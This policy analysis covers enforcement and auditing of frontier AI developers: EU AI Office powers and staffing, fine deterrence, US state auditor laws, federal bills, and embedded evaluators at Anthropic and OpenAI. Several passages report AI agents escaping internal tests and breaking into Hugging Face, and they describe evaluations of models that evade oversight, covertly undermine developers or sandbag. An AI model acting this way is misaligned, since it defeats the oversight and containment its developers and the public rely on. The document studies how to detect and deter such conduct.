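The office used Article 91 within a month. It probably sent the first requests for information before 29 August, the date Mondaq gives. Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, and Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote that weekend.

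The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. One went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models, and asked about security, independent evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. If Mondaq is right, most of the requests were about copyright and transparency rather than dangerous capabilities.

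In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many break-ins there had been, which had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. Both replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, cites people familiar with the matter who expect formal proceedings that month or in January. On 6 December the Commission had not fined anyone and, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), was still assessing the replies.

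Four months passed between OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face intrusion and its reply to the Commission. In that time, OpenAI's best model went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra. The office can still punish what happened in July, but an investigation this slow will rarely correct a model before the company has a better one.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Act may not cover internal testing because it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting round this exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

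Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's narrower view that the rules apply only once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That would weaken deterrence considerably. If one badly contained test in ten led to an escape that affected Europe, the expected penalty for running such a test would be only a tenth of what it would be if poor containment were itself a violation, even if the office detected every escape.

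### Thirty-six people

The unit responsible for the most capable models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official gave slightly different counts in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), with 38 people in the AI safety team, 34 in the compliance team and 145 in the whole office. Much of the office does other work.

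| | People |
|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | about 145 |
| AI safety team | 36 to just over 40 |
| Regulation and compliance team | 34 |
| Extra posts proposed by the Commission | 38 |
| Outside estimates of the number needed | over 150, at least 160, or 200 |

The Commission has only proposed the 38 extra posts, and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Some news reports wrongly described them as a new team about to start work.

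Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes the estimate of over 150 to a researcher named Touzet, evidently Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigned for firm enforcement. Two other estimates are similar. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 for implementing the Act and pointed out that Britain's institute already had over 150. None of the three estimates comes with a published breakdown of tasks and hours, so they are best read as informed guesses.

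The Commission has not accepted that its staff shortage is anywhere near that large. When Piotr Müller, another member of the Parliament, asked whether it had the technical capacity to enforce the rules, Virkkunen replied that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The request for 38 more posts suggests that the Commission sees some shortage. If all 38 went to the safety and compliance teams, the two would have about 110 people. But the office has also taken on the supervision of many AI systems, not just models, and in late 2025 it was already planning to hire 53 people for its additional central duties (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*).

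If there are ten frontier developers worldwide, 36 people works out to three or four per developer. METR and Redwood Research needed three people and six days at OpenAI to investigate a single incident, and they did not assess the company's precautions. The office could probably manage a few such investigations at once, but it could not also regularly monitor every developer's internal tests and build new tests as models outgrow the old ones.

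Touzet therefore wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Gujarat regulator similarly got more from visiting the worst plants than from visiting plants at random. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Dagens PS against devoting all resources to cyberattacks and loss of control just because they are in the headlines. The office can follow both recommendations by watching a few companies for many kinds of danger, but with so few specialists it will give some of those dangers little attention.

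### Pay and outside evaluators

Funding alone won't fill the posts quickly, because the EU's pay scales leave the office little room to offer higher salaries. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found the office advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn over $1 million. The British institute can exceed normal civil service pay. At least two people had left the AI Office for the British institute that year.

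Other hiring constraints make the shortage worse. Staff must be EU citizens, and many European specialists have moved to London or the United States. The office also faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty nine months after applications closed. The Brussels Times reports that by July 2026 the office had filled it with Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

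The office can use outside experts to get around some of these limits. It has a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, and the Commission can appoint members to carry out an evaluation without a separate competition. The Commission can also hire other experts from a standing list or through ordinary procurement. It has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, and one part of the contract covers testing AI agents. The EU's pay scales don't apply to contractors, and the office can hire a biosecurity laboratory for one test without employing its staff permanently.

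Contractors mainly supply skilled testing. They design tasks, attack safeguards, get the best performance out of a model and interpret the results. Officials still have to decide what to test, notice when a contractor's work is poor and turn a technical finding into a legal case. A panel of 60 advisers also can't replace 60 employees, because most of the advisers have other jobs.

The independence requirement also narrows the choice of experts. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months, as well as shared ownership, staff or resources. The rule guards against the conflicts of interest that spoiled Gujarat's audits, but the evaluators who know frontier models best usually learned about them by working with the developers. METR, for example, signed an agreement with Anthropic in September. The Commission could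 still appoint METR, since it only has to consider such ties, but the company under investigation can object.

Even good contractors will find little agreement on what counts as failure. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation in their sample, only six of them in binding law. Most of the provisions that name a type of test don't say what result would fail it. EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to test them adversarially, but doesn't require the testing to be independent. If the office accuses a company of inadequate testing, it may therefore have to argue in the same case about what adequate testing is.

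### Whether the fine is large enough

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in November. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, and the maximum fine, 3% of that, would be about $2 billion. Leaving out false alarms, the deterrence condition requires the chance of punishment times the fine to exceed the gain. The fine alone would deter a violation worth $1 billion in profit only if the company thinks it has at least about a 50% chance of paying the maximum. If the violation is worth more than $2 billion, the fine alone would not deter it even if detection were certain.

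The true maximum is probably lower, because the Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year, presumably the year before the fine. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, which implies revenue of roughly $5 billion in the first quarter and $12 billion in the second. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

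| Profit from the violation | Chance of paying the maximum needed if it is $2 billion | Chance needed if it is $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 13% | 17% |
| $500 million | 25% | 33% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 67% |
| $2 billion or more | no chance is enough | no chance is enough |

The chance in the table combines the chances of detecting and proving a violation with the share of the maximum fine imposed. Suppose the office detects 60% of violations, proves 70% of those it detects and imposes half the maximum on average. The expected fine for a violation is then 21% of the maximum, or $420 million if the maximum is $2 billion. That wouldn't deter a violation worth $500 million to the company, even though 60% would be an excellent detection rate. The Act also requires fines to be proportionate, so the Commission can't impose the maximum every time to make up for the cases it misses.

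Whether the fine deters a company depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rules. The maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days' revenue. If a new model raises sales by 20% and half of the extra revenue is profit, that fine equals the extra profit from releasing the model 110 days early. Skipping two weeks of testing would gain the company about an eighth of that, so a one-in-eight chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter it. The fine is therefore a plausible deterrent against small shortcuts, but it is far too small if the company believes that a few months' lead will decide who dominates the market, as in the race model.

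These sums leave out legal costs, the time managers would spend on the case, and the damage to the company's reputation, which could be considerable if customers or investors took a finding by the Commission seriously. All of these would make deterrence easier.

### Why market restriction matters

An order to withdraw a model can cost a company far more than a fine. A company that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose as much revenue in eight weeks without European sales as it would pay in the maximum fine, though it would also save the cost of serving those customers. The loss grows for as long as the restriction lasts, and the Act does not cap it. In principle, this could deter violations that are worth more than 3% of turnover to the company.

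But a restriction that ends as soon as the company complies may punish it very little. In the race model, slowing violators to the speed of everyone else didn't deter a company with a safe rival, because it lost nothing by trying. An Article 93 order that only makes a company carry out the tests it skipped has the same weakness. So do binding commitments, if the Commission accepts them without imposing a fine. Commitments can reduce a danger quickly and save the office years of litigation, but a company that expects to settle this way has less reason to comply before it is caught. The office can avoid this by also fining the company for the original violation.

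Companies must also believe that the Commission would restrict a model. European businesses and public services use these models every day, and many would object to losing them. The threat is most credible for a new model that they don't depend on yet, which is a reason to act before or soon after a release, and least credible for a company's main product. A European restriction also would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in California and using it there.

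### Early enforcement or caution

Researchers and civil society organisations wrote to the Commission's president before August, urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years". Companies are now deciding how much to spend on compliance, and they will doubt the threat of penalties that the Commission seems reluctant to use.

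Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. Its rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. No case produced a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. This precedent is encouraging for an office with few staff, since opening a case takes less work than winning one. However, the officials who enforced that law had more colleagues, as well as years of experience with competition cases, and the effect will fade if investigations never lead to penalties.

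The main arguments for caution are legal and political. The Commission could lose a case over the research exemption, and if the court ruled that internal testing lies outside the Act, every developer would know that some of the most dangerous practices carry no European penalty. The office is also small, and might handle every case badly if it opened several at once. Finally, the companies volunteered documents before the office demanded any, and they may share less if they expect everything to become evidence.

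The political risk comes mainly from Washington. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, fears that the US administration will treat AI enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. If the US responded to a $2 billion fine with tariffs, they could cost Europe more than the fine raised.

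Such threats weaken deterrence even if the United States never carries them out, because they make companies doubt that the Commission would dare to impose a large fine. If a company sees a one-in-four chance of a $2 billion fine, its expected cost is only $500 million. Delay by the Commission tends to confirm that doubt, so caution also weakens deterrence.

The office could reduce both risks by choosing its first cases carefully. Refusing to answer a request, giving misleading information and failing to report a serious incident are all easier to prove than inadequate containment of an unreleased model. The first two also carry the same maximum fine as inadequate containment and don't raise the question of the research exemption. A fine for misleading information would also protect the office's main source of knowledge about the companies. But it would be a poor substitute for a ruling on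 internal testing, because a company could answer every question honestly and still run dangerous tests that the Act doesn't cover.

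## Private auditors under state law in Illinois, California and Connecticut

Three American states rely on private bodies to evaluate AI instead of building up a public evaluator like the European AI Office, and they do little or no testing of their own. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California and Connecticut will approve independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems or developers against set criteria, but won't require anyone to use them.

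California already had a frontier AI law, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which requires disclosure but no audit. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while public bodies check their claims. They think California still needs to strengthen its capacity to check those claims.

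The table lists the main rules on auditors in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, GovBuddy's text of *SB 813* (2026) and the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use an auditor? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs |
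| Who pays | The developer | The developer may pay | Not specified, presumably the developer |
| Guaranteed access | All materials reasonably necessary | None | None |
| Who checks the auditor | No one | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Maximum fine for the developer | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None | None |

### Illinois: a compulsory audit and a small fine

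Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Many of its duties come from the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they have followed it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

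The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require the auditor to read the material on company premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect real secrets, but they leave less evidence for anyone who later wants to check the audit.

The plan has to cover models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Under such a law, an inquisitive auditor could have asked OpenAI about the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. But OpenAI's first warning came two months before the intrusion, so a yearly audit on a random date would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling between the two.

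The auditor reports whether the company followed its plan, but need not say whether the plan was good enough. The audit also leaves out the company's duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours. That duty is narrow. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

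The act also guarantees the state only a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The company may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so officials might learn that an auditor found a violation but not which safeguard failed.

A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own plan or makes misleading claims about it faces a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If a thorough audit costs $10 million, the low end of what the common-fund plan would charge each company, a developer would save $9 million by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. The act also doesn't let the state suspend a model after a bad audit.

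Publicity is probably a stronger deterrent. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days, and customers, insurers and people suing the company can read them.

The Illinois act forbids fees that depend on the audit's results, so a company can't pay directly for a clean report, but it can hire a more lenient firm the following year. The auditor in effect receives a flat fee, so it makes more profit if it spends less on experts and tools. Officials don't license auditors, repeat their tests or penalise them for missing violations. The act does require competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, which should exclude the worst firms, but among the rest it favours low-quality evaluators.

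### California: an official status that nobody has to use

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how a body becomes an IVO and how it can lose that status. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. The reasons for suspending an IVO may include poor standards, false statements, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

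Companies don't have to hire an IVO, so the law's effect depends on what they gain by hiring one. Weil describes a version that would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met an approved private body's standards. He wrote that it had failed, but the bill became law in a weaker form. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an approved standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A careful company therefore has some reason to pay for a rigorous audit, since the other side's lawyers can attack a weak one, but a company with something to hide can choose not to hire an IVO.

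A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general.

Lawmakers weakened the register's rules on independence. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company later therefore has a reason to be lenient.

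Even a register is expensive to run. The agency estimated $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The upper figure equals what Congress gives the federal testing centre, although the register won't test any models.

California's agency hasn't written the rules, so it is too early to say which evaluators the state will favour. The agency will be able to remove an incompetent IVO, but officials will rarely discover incompetence unless they recheck the IVO's work, which the law doesn't require. Each IVO's annual report must cover its methods, governance and funding, but doesn't have to include its audit findings. If the agency relies on these reports, companies will have little reason to choose an IVO that charges more because its audits are more thorough.

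### Connecticut: approval that an IVO can lose when harm occurs

Connecticut's pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. Each applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure whether a model meets that level. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes these as standards set by the state, but under the act the IVOs propose them and the state approves the IVOs.

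A company can use its certificate as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for harms that the IVO checked. It loses this advantage if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored the corrections the IVO required. The certificate has no weight when the attorney general or a state agency takes action. This limit is sensible because it prevents a lenient IVO from protecting a company from the regulator.

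The state can withdraw an IVO's approval if a certified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. Of all the provisions in these laws, this one comes closest to a vigilant incentive, which pays an evaluator unless someone finds unsafe practice it missed.

Connecticut's pilot favours high-quality evaluators for common harms, but hardly at all for the rare catastrophes that concern Illinois. If an IVO carelessly certifies a model that leaks personal data every few months, somebody will probably notice, and the IVO could lose its business. But if the model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, an IVO that certified it on the first day of the pilot would have about a 97% chance of reaching the last day without one.

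The department must also run the pilot within its existing budget, which may leave little money for checking IVOs before harm occurs. A university institute will help evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts. That may be enough time to learn whether companies take part, but not whether the certificates are reliable.

### The federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

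| Proposal | Who would evaluate | What the government could do with a finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private IVOs with a federal licence | Suspend or restrict a dangerous model | Introduced in the House in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator would set up the evaluations | Refuse to approve a model's release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Block a dangerous model or limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

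The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill closest to the state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The July version would require audits of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue, every six months according to Kalkar and colleagues but every year according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Weil expects developers to choose and pay the IVOs, as in Illinois. Unlike in Illinois, the government would license the IVOs and could revoke their licences, and Congress's own auditors would monitor whether there were enough IVOs.

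The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the order could also cover models the company uses only internally. A company that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges, which are the more serious threat to the largest developers. But the secretary would have to show that catastrophe was imminent, and an auditor's discovery of a poorly contained test would rarely prove that.

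Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could then delay a company without first catching a violation, as it usually must. This could be a powerful deterrent, since a delay of a few months can cost far more than a fine. But approval at release would not by itself have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in internal testing.

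The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would therefore cover incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion more directly than the other two. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

All three would leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act's earlier July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier audits. Illinois will let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard if that standard requires equally strict independent audits.

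Passage soon looks unlikely. Representative Jay Obernolte hoped that a combined bill could reach a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) are short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. President Trump, who would have to sign any bill, has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

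Even so, his administration's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois requires them.

### The dispute over private auditors

Supporters of IVOs think private bodies can keep up with AI better than legislators can. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing detailed technical standards into law. The British institute's experience supports this argument. Two models have beaten its Zero Energy hacking test, so a law that had made that test the official standard would already need amending.

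Private bodies can also pay staff more than governments can. Unlike the European AI Office, an IVO isn't bound by an official pay scale, and the developers that pay for its audits can afford high fees. Having developers pay also saves taxpayers money. Illinois also charges large developers for the state's own costs of administering the law.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, adds that licensed bodies can compete to improve their methods, while the government revokes the licences of those that do poor work. This competition would be valuable because nobody yet knows the best way to test frontier AI. But it will improve methods only if somebody finds out which bodies do poor work. Otherwise IVOs will compete on what customers can see, mainly price, speed and how much trouble the audit causes.

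The main objection is that developers choose and pay the bodies that judge them. A ban on fees that depend on results does not remove the conflict of interest, because an auditor still wants to keep its customers. An auditor that earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years has $50 million to lose by annoying it. Weil thinks IVOs will become lenient under these conditions, much as credit rating agencies did before 2008, and so do Kalkar and colleagues.

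Auditors may also sell other services to the companies they audit. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain kinds of consulting to their audit clients. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for independent verification organizations, so that they can't earn money by advising a company on how to pass. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a "financial interest" in each other, but doesn't specify whether a large consulting contract counts as one.

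Very few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for frontier developers or move in the same professional and social circles. Kalkar and colleagues report a warning that this could produce a "monoculture", in which evaluators share the developers' assumptions about which risks matter. Even honest evaluators could then overlook the same dangers as the developers. The state laws, the federal bills and the White House's deadline would all depend on this small group.

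Auditors also have no agreed standard for a good audit. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which exist for company accounts but barely exist for the safety of frontier models. No institution yet certifies AI evaluators. An auditor could therefore do very little and still claim to have met the standard, and a more rigorous competitor would struggle to prove otherwise.

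Public evaluators also lack agreed standards, but private auditors' conflict of interest comes from how these laws arrange payment, which legislators could change.

### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund and have no say in who evaluates them. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI and might benefit from such a fund, but their plan does address the weaknesses of the state laws. It would work roughly like this:

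1. A public or independent oversight body decides which IVOs qualify, and for which kinds of work. An IVO that can assess AI tutors would not automatically qualify to test hacking ability.
2. The law makes developers pay a fee in advance. The size of the fee depends on how much work the evaluation will take, for example because a model has changed substantially.
3. A separate fund administrator chooses an IVO with the right expertise, assigns it to the developer and pays it. Neither IVOs nor developers have a role in running the fund.
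4. Before testing, the IVO records the question it will answer, the version of the model, its methods and the access it needs.
5. If the developer objects to giving that access, it must suggest an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator makes a binding decision.
6. The developer and the oversight body receive the full report, and the public receives a statement of the result and its limits.

The IVO may also conclude that it had too little evidence to judge. Without that option, a company that withholds records could pass because the auditor found nothing wrong. In Illinois, an auditor has to say whether the company substantially complied, and the act does not cover cases where the auditor can't tell.

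Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest after four changes, one of which was that a third party assigned them, but assigning IVOs at random would be harder. If only two IVOs can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a developer has a good chance of guessing which one it will get, and may offer both other work. The fund would therefore also have to pay for training and for new IVOs to enter the market, and Kalkar and colleagues include both in its budget.

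### Repeating audits and inspecting auditors

Gujarat's auditors also knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the fund to repeat evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original IVO could veto this spending.

The formula for vigilant pay can be used to estimate roughly how often an AI regime would need to repeat audits. Suppose a second IVO finds 60% of what the first one missed. If the administrator repeats one audit in five, the payment at stake for the first IVO must exceed about eight times the cost of accuracy. If it repeats every audit, 1.7 times the cost is enough.

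Repeating every audit would be extravagant for 20,000 factories but is affordable for ten AI developers. At $10 million per audit, auditing all ten twice a year would cost $200 million, a little more than Anthropic alone takes in each day. It would be much harder to find enough people to do the audits than to fund them.

Repeat audits would also be less useful if evaluators think alike. If the second IVO shares most of the first one's blind spots and finds only 20% of what the first one missed, the payment at stake has to be five times the cost of accuracy, even when the administrator repeats every audit. The second IVO should therefore use different methods and, if possible, people with different backgrounds.

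American financial auditing offers another way to oversee auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, set up after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, inspects parts of completed audits. Mandatory fees on public companies and brokers fund the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the board does not make auditors independent of their customers. A state could therefore copy it without creating a common fund.

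For AI, Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body inspect some audits at random, as well as the most important ones and those that attract credible complaints. An IVO that had drawn unsupported conclusions would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments while the body reviewed its status.

To find dangers that an auditor's whole method missed, the oversight body could slip test cases with known answers into the auditor's ordinary work, another idea that Kalkar and colleagues take from forensic laboratories. A developer could, for instance, help the body prepare a model with a hidden dangerous ability, or a set of records containing known violations. If an IVO found 12 of 20 planted violations, its detection rate for violations of that kind would be about 60%. Clean cases would reveal its false alarm rate.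 Planted problems may be easier or harder to find than real ones, but these estimates would still be better than having none, and nobody has yet measured either rate.

California could adopt some of these remedies without a new law. Its agency is still writing the procedures for suspending IVOs and could base them on inspections and planted tests. A compulsory common fund would need new legislation, because SB 813 expressly lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses. Illinois already collects fees from developers to administer its law, but legislators would have to give an official the power to assign auditors or recheck their work. They have until January 2028, when the first audit requirement takes effect.

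## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The yearly audits that Illinois will require can easily miss a danger that lasts a few weeks. After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay on 12 September to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. Anthropic has since come fairly close to keeping its promise, whereas OpenAI has agreed to four narrower assessments.

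### What access lets an evaluator find

An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model can find some dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards in that version. But the evaluator can't tell whether the company is running a riskier model internally, or whether staff are containing it properly.

With access to the model's internals and training records, the evaluator can also look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, and repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether it reported only the flattering results. The evaluator may find from the training records that the company accidentally rewarded bad behaviour.

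An evaluator needs to talk to staff and see records of internal use to learn what the company does in practice. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that a company's best-known product is well controlled but misses a more dangerous system elsewhere. An evaluator who tested only OpenAI's products in July 2026 would have missed such a system, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

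Their framework sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Typical access and length | What it can detect | What it can't rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Prompting several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
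| 2 (moderate) | Some model internals, samples of training records and staff interviews, for months | Carelessness; selective reporting of results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Full access to all models and authority to examine anything, for several years | Most concealment; undisclosed large training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
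| 4 (very high) | Continuous checks of hardware and records, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third level might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if companies and funders soon invested heavily in the methods.

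At the first two levels, evaluators have to assume that the company is honest about anything they don't examine. Such audits can discourage carelessness but would do little to deter a company willing to hide an unsafe training run.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

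The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries architectural details could leak, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

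METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

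Other evaluators get less access. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, so if one publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing or Anthropic withheld approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and don't need approval to publish. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can criticise them publicly.

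METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's AI is improving illustrates what inside information can add, though Anthropic describes the study as separate from the embedded team. In its public August report, Anthropic had put the speed-up of its research below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

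METR also interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could say about its more detailed estimates. Readers therefore couldn't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

### Four assessments at OpenAI

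OpenAI described its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator has its own question:

| Evaluator | Question | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect this? | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems |
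| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and what did its monitors miss? | Saved versions of the model and records from that run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment after training? | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and selected tests and results |
| Goodfire | What do the models' internals show about problems during training? | Internal models and systems |

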